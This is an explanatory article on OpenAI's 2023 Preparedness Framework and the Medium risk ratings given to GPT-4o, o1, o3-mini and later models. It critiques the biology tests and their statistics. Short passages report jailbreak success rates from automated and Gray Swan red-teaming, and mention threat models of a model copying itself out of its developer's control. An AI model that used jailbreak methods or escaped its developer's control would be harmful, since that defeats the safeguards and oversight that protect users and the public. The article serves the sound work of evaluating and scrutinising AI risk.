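# OpenAI's first Medium risk ratings: GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini

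## What a Medium rating meant under OpenAI's 2023 framework

When OpenAI releases a major model, it publishes a system card, which describes the safeguards it added and the safety tests that its staff and outside groups ran. From August 2024, these cards included a scorecard that rated the model Low, Medium, High or Critical for each of four kinds of catastrophic risk. Over the following months, GPT-4o received the first Medium rating for persuasion, o1-preview the first for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and o3-mini the first for autonomy.

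The scale comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a company policy dated 18 December 2023. OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. It tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Low means that a category is "not yet a significant problem", and Critical is the highest rating. OpenAI rated the categories separately because a model can improve in one without improving in another, and it wanted its commitments to apply as soon as any single category rose. It acknowledged that it had little evidence for where to set the thresholds, and called those from Medium upwards "speculative".

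### Medium and High in each category

In the CBRN category, a model rated Low is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A model rated Medium gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to "existing experts" in a relevant advanced field, making them better able to create a known threat. The rating rises to High if the model "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector" or helps "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" create a known threat. OpenAI's example of basic training is an introductory undergraduate course in biology.

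The second route matters most for the 2024 ratings. OpenAI reasoned that helping experts adds limited risk, since they already have knowledge and reputations. Enabling people who have taken only one course to do the same work is riskier, because there are far more of them and because biological and chemical weapons are less constrained by materials than nuclear ones. Luca Righetti, writing in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argued that a layperson would probably need coaching and troubleshooting through hands-on laboratory work, as well as the advanced knowledge that an expert might look up. A test showing that a model helps experts plan can therefore support a Medium rating without showing whether the model would help a novice in the laboratory.

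Among the Medium and High definitions, only the one for Medium cybersecurity risk includes a number. A model reaches Medium if it raises the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations past some threshold on key tasks. OpenAI's example is a time saving of more than twofold. A model reaches High if, with tools, it can find and demonstrate valuable attacks on well-defended systems "without human intervention", or carry out a whole operation itself when given a detailed strategy.

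OpenAI rated persuasion by the level of human content a model could produce at almost no cost. Low meant a low-quality article. Medium meant "typical human-written content", such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with an ordinary stranger. High meant the effect of "a country-wide change agent". OpenAI didn't define that phrase, but it evidently meant someone who can move a nation's politics, since the danger it named at this level was to elections. The gap between Medium and High is very wide. At Medium, OpenAI was mainly concerned about price, because political campaigns and scammers would gain the equivalent of a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

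Model autonomy is the ability to act over many steps without a person directing each one. A Low model takes single actions when told to. A model can again qualify as Medium in two ways. The first is to "robustly complete a diverse set of chained actions and acquire resources", for example by renting a cloud server or finishing a paid job on the freelance site Fiverr. The second is to do well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial codebase, using a basic scaffold (software around a model that lets it use tools and keep working over many steps). The second test is fairly undemanding, and a good coding model could pass it without meeting the first. High requires open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a real production codebase, of a kind that would be a significant step towards a model improving itself.

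### From test results to a level

Words like "meaningfully" and "robustly" leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness team starts with tests it calls indicators. OpenAI explained in the September 2024 system card for o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini that an indicator maps a test result to a possible risk level. Suppose a score above some mark on a biology test points to Medium. If a model passes or comes near that mark, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, examines the data more closely and decides the level, so passing does not automatically make the model Medium.

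The group, whose members are appointed by OpenAI's leadership, has an advisory role. Under the framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision and may do so without consulting the group, but the board can reverse it. The cards describe the group's role slightly inconsistently. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says the group "recommended" a classification, and OpenAI used the same verb for o3-mini, but the o1 cards say the group "classified" the models. Either way, OpenAI rated its own models, though the framework promised that independent third parties would audit the scorecard tests at intervals specified by the group, or whenever leadership or the board asked.

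Each category can have two ratings. The pre-mitigation rating describes a research version of the model, without the extra safety training that the public version receives. The post-mitigation rating describes a version that has the training needed for launch. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on both versions. The pre-mitigation rating determines how well OpenAI must guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), because someone who stole them could get around the safeguards. Release depends on the post-mitigation rating, because users only get the version with safeguards.

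In the framework's sample scorecard, whose contents are invented, safeguards lower the persuasion and autonomy ratings from Medium to Low. The Safety Advisory Group, however, gave the o1 models the same ratings after mitigation as before, "to err on the side of caution". This was the stricter choice, and it meant that permission to release the models depended on the finding that even the versions without safety training were below High, not on their safeguards.

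Under the CBRN definitions, testers look for uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) shows how to measure uplift, using the earlier model GPT-4. Researchers gave written tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students. A random half of each group had only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4, and the uplift was the difference between the halves' results. The experts who had GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

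Uplift depends on the person as much as on the model, so the same system can help an expert a lot and a beginner very little, or the reverse. It also depends on the baseline, which in the 2023 definition of Low is "existing resources". Those improve every year, partly because they come to include older AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, sets the baseline for biological and chemical threats as the tools available in 2021.

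Testers can also underestimate a model. It may fail a task when a tester asks once in plain words, then solve it after the tester improves the prompt, adds software tools or trains the model further on similar problems. Drawing out a model's abilities in this way is called elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute points to research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as multiplying the computing power used in training by between five and twenty. OpenAI therefore committed in the framework to testing the "worst known case" for each category, including versions it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse.

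A score for the worst known case records only the best result among the set-ups that testers tried. The danger depends on the best result from any set-up, including those people might find after release. That result can be higher than the score but, on the same test, cannot be lower. OpenAI (2024) acknowledged this in the December system card for the full o1 model, where it told readers to treat its evaluations as "a lower bound for potential risks". It wrote that further fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds might draw more out of the model, and that people who talk to a model for weeks might respond in ways that a short study would miss.

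A high score on a demanding and relevant test is good reason to think a model has reached a risk level. A low score is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the test set-up may be at fault, and someone has to show whether the set-up or the model was responsible. A Medium rating means that a model has reached Medium but not High, and it is much harder to establish that it has not reached High.

### What the level decided

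The framework's duties begin at High. Once any category reaches High before mitigation, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must harden its security against theft of the model. After mitigation, every category must be at Medium or below for OpenAI to release the model, and at High or below for it to develop the model further, except for work that makes the model safer. These were public promises with no regulator to enforce them, and OpenAI (2025) restated them in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments.

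The scorecards also give an overall level, equal to the highest level in any category, so a model with one borderline Medium gets the same overall rating as a model with three clear ones. The *GPT-4o System Card* attributes this rule to the framework. The framework does not state it explicitly, but its release rule has the same effect, because a High in any one category is enough to stop a launch.

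A hypothetical model rated Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity, CBRN and autonomy, both before and after mitigation, would be Medium overall. OpenAI could release it immediately, and the framework would not require new safeguards, tighter security or limits on who may use it.

Suppose the testers find a better way of prompting the model, and its persuasion rating before mitigation rises to High while nothing else changes. The framework includes a very similar scenario. The Preparedness team reports its evidence, and once the chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts it, the launch stops. OpenAI has to protect the model against the people most likely to want to steal it, who in this case would probably include foreign disinformation groups. The team then proposes mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or offering it only to trusted customers, and leadership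 approves the plan. The testers then measure again, and what OpenAI may do depends on the new post-mitigation rating.

| | Original model | Persuasion raised to High, before mitigation | If mitigation works | If mitigation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| CBRN | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low | Low | Low |
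| Overall | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Release | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Further development | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Extra security against theft | Not required | Required | Required | Required |

The extra security stays in place even when mitigation works, because someone who stole the model might still be able to use its High capability. Development can continue unless a category reaches Critical and OpenAI cannot reduce it to High.

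A move from Low to Medium triggered no comparable requirements. Righetti wrote of o1-preview in Planned Obsolescence that OpenAI had not committed to any special safety measures at Medium, whereas a High rating would have ruled out an immediate release. OpenAI said that by December 2024 it had increased its monitoring for CBRN and persuasion risks because of the Medium ratings. It said it had also introduced a new refusal behaviour for political persuasion tasks as part of a wider strengthening of its safeguards. These measures count in OpenAI's favour, but its own rules would have allowed it to release the models without them.

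OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced a version that kept only the High and Critical levels, which had specific commitments attached, and moved persuasion out of the framework. In the new text, OpenAI also wrote that its "models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked.

That reason soon stopped applying. In July 2025 OpenAI said it was treating ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks for users, as High capability, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

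## The ratings, model by model, and how OpenAI presented them

OpenAI rated the seven models below on this scale between August 2024 and February 2025, and all seven were Medium overall. The table gives the date of each system card and marks OpenAI's first published Medium rating in each category.

| Model | Date of card | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
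| GPT-4o | 8 August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium (first) | Low |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | Low | Medium (first) | Medium | Low |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium (first) |
| Deep research | 25 February 2025 | Medium (first) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

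GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI trained the o-series models, from o1-preview to o3-mini, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Deep research is a tool in ChatGPT that searches the web and writes long reports, using an early version of o3. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model at the time, but it lacked the o-series' training in reasoning.

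### Which rating came first

GPT-4o was rated Medium for persuasion five weeks before the o1-preview card appeared, although some accounts describe o1 as the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in any category. The new Medium in the September card was for CBRN, and OpenAI gave it to both o1-preview and o1-mini. The titles may have added to the confusion, because OpenAI called both the September card and the December card "OpenAI o1 System Card", although only the second covers the finished o1. In December, OpenAI gave o1 the same levels in all four categories as o1-preview and o1-mini.

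GPT-4o's position as the first OpenAI model rated Medium is less significant than it sounds, because no earlier OpenAI model had a published scorecard and GPT-4o would have been the first at whatever level it received. GPT-4 might also have received a Medium for persuasion if OpenAI had published a rating for it.

The other three firsts record a change. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN in August and o1-preview Medium in September, using some of the same biology questions. Both cards focused on biological threats. The scorecard entry in the *GPT-4o System Card* is for "Biological Threats", and OpenAI explained in September that it concentrated its CBRN work on biology because the barriers to entry were lowest there. In the December card for o1, OpenAI added chemical threats to the heading and gave radiological and nuclear threats their own section.

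Every model before o3-mini was rated Low for autonomy. OpenAI attributed o3-mini's Medium rating to better coding and research engineering. It added that the model still did poorly on tests of real-world machine-learning research, an ability required for a High rating.

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), deep research was the first model with a Medium rating for cybersecurity. It was also the first with a Medium in every category, so OpenAI had gone from one Medium to four in under seven months. GPT-4.5, a larger model, followed two days later with only two Medium ratings. OpenAI (2025) described it as "not a frontier model" and reported that it scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the preparedness tests.

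### One label for each category

OpenAI's web pages for the cards show the ratings as a short list, with a coloured label beside each category. The four possible levels and the two rules on release and further development appear below the list. The web version of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, a typical example, lists the model as Medium for CBRN but doesn't show whether it only just reached that level or nearly reached High, or how confident the Safety Advisory Group was. The sample scorecard in the 2023 framework showed separate levels before and after mitigation, but these lists show only one level per category.

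GPT-4o's Medium label doesn't show how narrow the result behind it was. The *GPT-4o System Card* says that the Safety Advisory Group recommended classifying the model, before mitigations, as "borderline medium" for persuasion. The scorecard lists it as Medium, with a note underneath that the model's abilities "marginally cross" the threshold from Low. OpenAI had rated text and voice separately, against thresholds it had registered in advance, and voice was rated Low. The text result made the model Medium for persuasion, and because the highest category sets the overall level, it made the whole model Medium too.

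OpenAI also rated deep research Medium for CBRN, but warned in the text that, on several biology tests, its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would count as High. Medium therefore covered both a model that had barely left Low in one category and one that had almost reached High in another.

OpenAI wrote that deep research had passed the Medium threshold on a set of hacking exercises but not the High one. Its explanation didn't give a figure for either threshold, so readers couldn't easily work out the margin for themselves. OpenAI attributed the thresholds to the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't contain a pass mark for such exercises.

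OpenAI did start to publish margins of error for some individual tests. In the February 2025 cards, it calculated 95% confidence intervals for models' single-attempt scores. It resampled each model's recorded attempts at each question many times and measured how much the average score varied. The intervals reflect chance variation in a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, but not how the score might have changed with different questions. OpenAI warned that the intervals could be too narrow on very small tests, especially where a model had made few attempts at a question and nearly always passed or failed.

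The levels had no comparable range. One would have been hard to calculate, since a panel set each level by judgement after looking at many tests. But the panel could have stated its confidence in words on the scorecard, much as it had done with "borderline" in the text for GPT-4o.

### The late card for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about three months before it published the card. At launch it said that the model did not score above Medium in any category, which left open anything from four Low ratings to four Medium ratings. In late July it added a note to the GPT-4o page rating the model Medium overall, both before and after mitigation. OpenAI had committed in its framework to a scorecard with a level for each category, but it did not publish those levels until 8 August.

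Some of the testing also came after the launch. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, external red teamers, people OpenAI asked to look for harmful behaviour, worked from early March to late June. METR and Apollo Research, two outside organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed the model after OpenAI had released the text version. The card concentrates on the voice features, which OpenAI was still introducing to a limited group of users, so publishing it in August was reasonable for those. But August was late for text, the only part of the model to reach Medium, because people had been using text since May.

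From September, OpenAI generally published a model's card on the day it released the model, but deep research was an exception. OpenAI released it first to subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan, then did further automated and human testing before widening access.

### The same level before and after mitigation

The Safety Advisory Group cautiously kept the o1 models at the same risk levels after mitigation, although it had some evidence for lowering them. OpenAI found that the trained versions of o1-preview and o1-mini consistently refused to answer certain stages of the biology questions, so it left them out of the combined results. The trained version of deep research later scored zero on all the practical stages of those questions because it reliably refused them, and it still received a Medium rating.

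A risk rating is a better guide to what a determined user could obtain if it assumes that refusals may fail. Users can sometimes get round refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. OpenAI reported that when outside testers used automated methods to rework requests the models had refused, o1-preview resisted 44% of the time and o1-mini only 15%. In December OpenAI described a similar exercise on the platform of Gray Swan, a company that invites people to try to break AI models. About 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the difference to o1's longer and more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals.

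However, this caution didn't restrict OpenAI's releases, since the company could release a Medium model as freely as a Low one. The same policy would have blocked the launch of a model rated High before mitigation. We can't tell from the o1 ratings what the group would have done in that case.

o1's refusals lowered its rating for radiological and nuclear threats but not for biological ones, and OpenAI did not explain the difference. Nine specialists questioned a version of o1 without safety training and assessed each conversation against the framework's levels. They rated some of the conversations Medium, but the version with safety training refused all the prompts rated Medium or High, and OpenAI rated it Low.

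If refusals were too unreliable to lower the biological rating, it is hard to see why they were enough for the nuclear one. One reason may be that the specialists had rated most of the conversations Low to begin with. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon. The Low nuclear rating did not change the overall CBRN rating, which the chemical and biological part kept at Medium.

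### Safeguards announced with the ratings

In the December card, OpenAI listed the closer monitoring and the refusal of political persuasion tasks among its responses to the o-series' greater abilities and the Medium ratings. Its other measures included filtering training data to remove sensitive material that could help spread CBRN weapons, running automated classifiers to detect unsafe use, and continuing to invest in information and technical security. The new refusals came out of its work on deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to apply OpenAI's safety policies as it reasons.

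Not all of this can have resulted from the ratings, because developers filter training data before there is a model to test. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI had also filtered CBRN material out of the training data for GPT-4o, which it rated Low for CBRN.

The refusal to write political persuasion is a more likely example of a measure prompted by a Medium rating, but it did not appear until almost four months after the first Medium rating for persuasion. In September, the trained version of o1-preview still wrote short political messages for OpenAI's tests, and people found them slightly more persuasive than GPT-4o's. By December, the trained version of o1 refused to write them, so OpenAI had to leave it out of the comparison.

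OpenAI published a longer list for deep research, which was rated Medium in all four categories. For cybersecurity, OpenAI said it was tracking and disrupting high-priority attackers and sharing intelligence about them. For persuasion, it added investigations of suspected influence operations, extremism and improper political activity. The only item specific to autonomy was developing threat models, which describe how a model might copy itself out of its developer's control or improve itself. This work was meant to prepare for later models and did not restrict what people could do with deep research. OpenAI also encouraged others to prepare for a world where the information needed to make biological weapons is much easier to get, for instance by improving the physical security of relevant materials.

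Two days later OpenAI published much the same list for GPT-4.5. It included the cybersecurity monitoring and the work on autonomy threats, although GPT-4.5 was rated Low in both categories. By then the safeguards seem to have applied to OpenAI's products in general, regardless of each model's rating.

### How the press read the GPT-4o card

News coverage of the GPT-4o card led with the overall risk level. Business Today published *GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk, according to OpenAI's latest assessment* (2024) the day after the card came out. The Verge also reported that the researchers had found the model to be "medium" risk, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*.

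Under the framework, "medium risk" meant that GPT-4o could write about as persuasively as an ordinary person, and that OpenAI had found no other category above Low. Neither headline mentions persuasion or the word "borderline", so someone who read only the headline could easily take the rating as a judgement on how dangerous the model was in general.

The coverage also made it seem that the testing was complete before the launch. Business Today described the card as an account of risk evaluations from before the May release, although some of the testing came later.

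The trade site Maginative took a much more favourable view. Its article *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* presented the card as an apparent reply to the former employees and outside observers who had been accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety since the previous November. It said the card told "a completely different story" about the company, one of thoughtful and methodical work. The card did contain far more detail than OpenAI had given at launch, including results unflattering to the model. But it could not settle the argument about OpenAI's priorities, because a critic could object that the company had released the model three months before publishing the evidence.

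## Written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting

OpenAI gave its first Medium rating for CBRN to o1-preview and o1-mini. It wrote that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which met its Medium threshold. It also wrote that they did not enable non-experts to create one, because that "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". If the models did enable non-experts to create one, the rating should have been High.

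OpenAI had no laboratory results to support its claims about non-experts. It was still developing a practical test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and used written questions as an early indicator. Much of the evidence on whether o1-preview could guide a beginner through laboratory work therefore comes from written tests.

### How the tests worked

OpenAI wrote the biorisk questions, which require long-form answers, with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The questions cover five stages, from the first idea for an attack to the release of the agent. A version of o1-preview without safety training marked the answers against a detailed rubric, and OpenAI averaged the marks over 200 trials. Versions of both o1 models without safety training did well on the four stages that involve physical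 work, often much better than GPT-4o, but did badly on the idea stage.

o1-preview marked its own answers, so if it had a fact wrong, it could accept the same mistake in an answer. OpenAI checked the marking against a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the rubric, but it didn't publish how often the two agreed. In the January 2025 card for o3-mini, OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, because models without safety training could already put this kind of information together quite well. That supports the Medium rating, but it is weak evidence about how much the models could help with laboratory work.

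In September, OpenAI used three multiple-choice tests to assess laboratory skills. Two came from LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests by the research organisation FutureHouse. In ProtocolQA, the model reads instructions with a serious error for a common experiment and a description of what went wrong. It then chooses the right fix. In Cloning Scenarios, it works out the result of a multi-step plan for cutting, joining and copying DNA.

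OpenAI created the other test with Gryphon. It covers tacit knowledge, which people in a field have but rarely write down. An outsider could answer some of the questions only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others concern faults that only someone who had tried the procedure would recognise.

OpenAI asked a model each multiple-choice question 32 times and graded its most common answer. This score tends to be higher than the score for a single attempt, because occasional mistakes don't change the most common answer. In December, OpenAI added tests with written answers, virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and two sets of nuclear questions.

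| Test | Answer format | Questions | Scoring | Human comparison in OpenAI's cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk | Free text | Not stated | AI grader with a rubric | Expert answers, in a separate study |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | 108 | Consensus of 32 | None |
| Cloning Scenarios | Multiple choice | 33 | Consensus of 32 | None |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | Not stated | Consensus of 32 | From December: median expert 57%, expert consensus 80% |
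| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short answer | 108 | Single attempts | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 57% |
| BioLP-Bench | Short answer | 800 | Single attempts | Average expert 38.4% |
| SecureBio virology | Multiple choice, with images | 350 | Consensus of 32 | From January: models above the average human |
| General nuclear knowledge | Multiple choice | 222 | Consensus of 32 | None |
| Expert nuclear knowledge | Multiple choice | 87 | Consensus of 32 | None |

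Jake Hecla, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, wrote both sets of nuclear questions. The larger set covers nuclear engineering topics relevant to preventing the spread of weapons, and the smaller one requires expert and tacit knowledge. The safety-trained o1 scored 20 points above GPT-4o on the larger set and 70% on the smaller one. It evidently answered these questions, although it had refused the riskier prompts from OpenAI's nuclear specialists.

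Without an expert score, readers can't tell whether 70% is typical of a student or a specialist. The smaller set has only 87 questions, so its sampling error is about ten points in either direction, as large as the later gap between o1 and the lower-scoring o3-mini.

### The September scores and their margin of error

OpenAI published these consensus scores in September:

| Model | ProtocolQA | Cloning Scenarios | Tacit knowledge |
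|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| o1-mini, before mitigation | 63.9% | 39.4% | 70.0% |
| o1-mini, after mitigation | 67.6% | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| o1-preview, before mitigation | 74.5% | 39.4% | 69.1% |
| o1-preview, after mitigation (near-final) | 73.1% | 36.4% | 66.7% |

OpenAI added that the final o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA. It didn't give the final model's scores on the other two tests.

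Four of the five Cloning Scenarios results are identical. Scores of 39.4% and 36.4% on 33 questions correspond to 13 and 12 correct answers, so the highest and lowest scores differ by one question. Luca Righetti, who examined these tests in an article in Planned Obsolescence, wondered whether the measurement had gone wrong. That's possible, but closely related models could also get the same total on so few questions.

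The larger problem is that 33 questions are too few for a precise estimate. If they are a random sample of all the cloning problems that FutureHouse could have set, the standard error of the score is √(0.394 × 0.606 ÷ 33), or about 8.5 percentage points. A 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on each side) runs from roughly 23% to 56%. Random guessing would score about 20%, and FutureHouse's human experts scored about 60%, so the model could be barely better than guessing or nearly as good as the experts.

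The confidence intervals that OpenAI began publishing in early 2025 would not have shown this, because they did not account for how the choice of questions affected the score. A risk rating depends on how the model would handle problems that aren't in the exam.

The evidence for a gain on ProtocolQA is stronger. GPT-4o got 62 of the 108 questions right and the near-final o1-preview got 79, a difference of almost 16 points. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 28 points. For the final model, the gain was about 24 points, with an interval from 12 to 35. The models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably narrow these intervals. o1-preview was very likely better than GPT-4o at this kind of troubleshooting.

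On tacit knowledge, OpenAI described o1-preview (before mitigation) and o1-mini as "non-trivially outperforming GPT-4o". The scores don't really support that. Before mitigation, o1-preview led by 2.4 points and o1-mini by 3.3, and after mitigation both scored the same as GPT-4o. By the same rough calculation, the test would have needed about 1,500 questions to distinguish even the 3.3-point lead from sampling error.

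The *GPT-4o System Card* gives GPT-4o's score on the tacit-knowledge test as 69%, based on the consensus of 10 attempts rather than 32. o1-preview's best published score a month later, in September, was 69.1%. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats and o1-preview Medium, so this test can't explain the difference between the ratings.

### Righetti's rule-out argument

Righetti worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded LAB-Bench, and asked whether the three multiple-choice tests could show that o1-preview was below High risk. Righetti's argument has four premises.

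Premise 1: To reach High by helping novices, a model would probably have to coach them through laboratory work.

Premise 2: OpenAI's test evidence that o1-preview could not do this consisted of three multiple-choice tests.

A written test can rule out the dangerous ability only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it.

Premise 4: None of the three tests meets both conditions.

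Conclusion: The tests do not show that o1-preview was below High.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, so the pool is a good test for ruling people out. Passing it doesn't show that someone can cross the Channel, and failing to cross the Channel wouldn't show that someone couldn't rescue a child from a pool.

ProtocolQA is easy enough that a model that failed it badly would probably be a poor laboratory coach, since it asks about errors in basic experiments and supplies the possible answers. But the final o1-preview scored 81%, while FutureHouse's experts, who could use Google, scored about 79%. OpenAI did not include the experts' score in its system card.

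The tacit-knowledge test is harder to judge. Neither OpenAI nor Gryphon had published sample questions, and the September card gave no expert score. Righetti pointed out that difficult multiple-choice tests often contain faulty questions, so 69% might already be as high as an expert could score. Without a human comparison, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had passed.

o1-preview did worse than the experts on Cloning Scenarios, but a model could do badly on this test and still be useful to a novice. The test may well be harder than helping a novice, since FutureHouse designed it to find out whether models could assist professional biologists. The experts used specialised software and typically took 10 to 60 minutes per question. Some biological threats involve no cloning, and for some viruses the cloning may be simpler than in the test.

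OpenAI also gave models computer tasks from laboratory work, such as ordering DNA, and concluded that the models could not yet automate such work. This is only a small objection to Premise 2, because doing a task for someone is different from advising them. The result therefore adds little evidence about whether a model's advice could help novices.

Premise 3 may be too strict, because a mediocre score on a moderately relevant test should still lower our estimate of the risk a little. Several such scores might lower it a lot if they were independent, but these weren't. All three tests used multiple choice and none involved a person at a laboratory bench, so any flaw in that approach would affect them all.

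A failed test rules out dangerous help only if the help depends on the tested ability, so "easier" is also not quite the right condition. Laboratory help draws on many abilities, and a model can lack one that looks simple while having the ones a novice needs. Keeping track of DNA fragments in one's head, for example, is not necessary, because a novice could use software for it. The dependence condition is harder to meet than "easier", which strengthens Righetti's conclusion.

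OpenAI's best reply is that its judgement didn't depend on the scores. A chatbot can't do lab work, and practical skill takes time to learn even with a good teacher. This is a plausible reason to doubt that o1-preview could turn a novice into a competent experimenter. But the definition of High requires only "meaningfully improved assistance" that enables a person with basic training to succeed, and coaching can provide that. If a chatbot's inability to do lab work were decisive, even a far more knowledgeable chatbot would stay below High.

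Righetti concluded only that the published tests couldn't show whether o1-preview had reached High, not that it had. That conclusion is correct on the September evidence.

### New questions and expert scores in December

OpenAI's card for the finished o1 addressed part of this criticism. OpenAI rewrote the 108 ProtocolQA questions so that models had to propose the fix themselves, and gave the new version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42%, and the experts' consensus scored 57%. OpenAI changed the consensus figure to 54% in January without explanation.

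All the models did worse than the median expert. o1 and o1-preview beat GPT-4o by eight points, and in January OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 23% after mitigation, which it described as similar to both o1 models. So a model that had scored 81% on multiple-choice questions scored about 23% without the answer options. Part of the drop came from a change in scoring. Chart labels in the web version of the December card show that the new test used single attempts instead of a consensus. Experts' scores also fell, from about 79% to 42%, although these were different people. The models' scores fell further, which suggests that multiple choice had inflated their scores more than the experts'.

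This is the strongest written evidence OpenAI published for a rating below High. The questions involved egregious errors in common protocols, so they were plausibly easier than the problems a novice would meet working with a dangerous pathogen. The models also did clearly worse than experts.

A model that scores below the median expert could still help a beginner in the laboratory. The median expert also failed more than half the questions, and scientists with PhDs can certainly help beginners. Judging uplift requires a comparison with novices, but OpenAI published no novice score on this test. If people with one biology course would have scored 5% on their own, a model that scored 23% might have helped them considerably.

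On the Gryphon test of tacit knowledge, by contrast, every model in the December comparison beat the new median expert score of 57%, though none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. In January OpenAI added that the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%. GPT-4o had already scored higher than that in August, when OpenAI rated it Low, so a model could outscore most PhD-level experts on this test without receiving a Medium rating.

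Righetti had correctly suspected that 69% might match expert performance. But the experts' consensus score was 11 points higher, so faulty questions hadn't capped scores at 69%. The models had passed the test by the rule-out standard, so their results offered no reassurance about novices.

OpenAI also introduced 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had faced in their careers. The o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points. OpenAI treated the result only as context because it marked answers against one ideal response, so a model could lose the mark for suggesting a different remedy that would also work. OpenAI gave no human score for this set.

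The December card omitted Cloning Scenarios, the only September test with a visible gap between o1-preview and human experts, although it was also the smallest test and perhaps the least relevant to weapons. OpenAI kept its statement about non-experts the same in December and made one small change in January, writing that models could not "yet" replace hands-on skills.

### When similar tests disagree

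In BioLP-Bench, which resembles the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, models look for mistakes in laboratory protocols and write short answers. OpenAI reported that the average expert scored 38.4%, o1-preview 36% and o1 33–34%. In January, o3-mini reached the expert score.

Experts scored about the same on both tests, at 38% and 42%, but o1-preview came close to them on BioLP-Bench and reached only about half their score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. The experts' similar scores suggest that o1-preview's lower score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended was not simply due to that test being harder.

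The choice of experts may explain some of this. BioLP-Bench used graduate students because of a limited budget, whereas OpenAI recruited scientists with PhDs. If the graduate students were less skilled and still scored almost as well, BioLP-Bench is probably the easier test, and the models' higher scores on it make sense. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a paper on a biosecurity test for AI agents, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an expert. Its human baseline came from people with biology PhDs and at least two years of programming experience, and it warns that other groups would get different results.

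The gap between two models also varies between the tests, which a difference between human groups can't explain. BioLP-Bench's creator noted that GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had similar scores on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, at 53% and 48%. On BioLP-Bench, GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude only 7%. The cause was unknown, but the difference in answer format is one possible explanation, given how far scores fell when OpenAI removed the answer options from ProtocolQA.

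BioLP-Bench has 800 questions, but OpenAI reported that they come from just 11 protocols. A model that knows a few of those protocols well could gain marks on hundreds of questions, so the test is less precise than one with 800 unrelated questions. OpenAI considered its own open-ended test more diverse and better verified.

This disagreement is a serious problem for a risk rating. A reader who saw only the BioLP-Bench result would conclude that o1-preview could troubleshoot experiments about as well as a trained biologist, while one who saw only the ProtocolQA Open-Ended result would conclude that it was much worse. OpenAI usefully published both results but didn't explain how the Safety Advisory Group had weighed them.

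### The Virology Capabilities Test and later results

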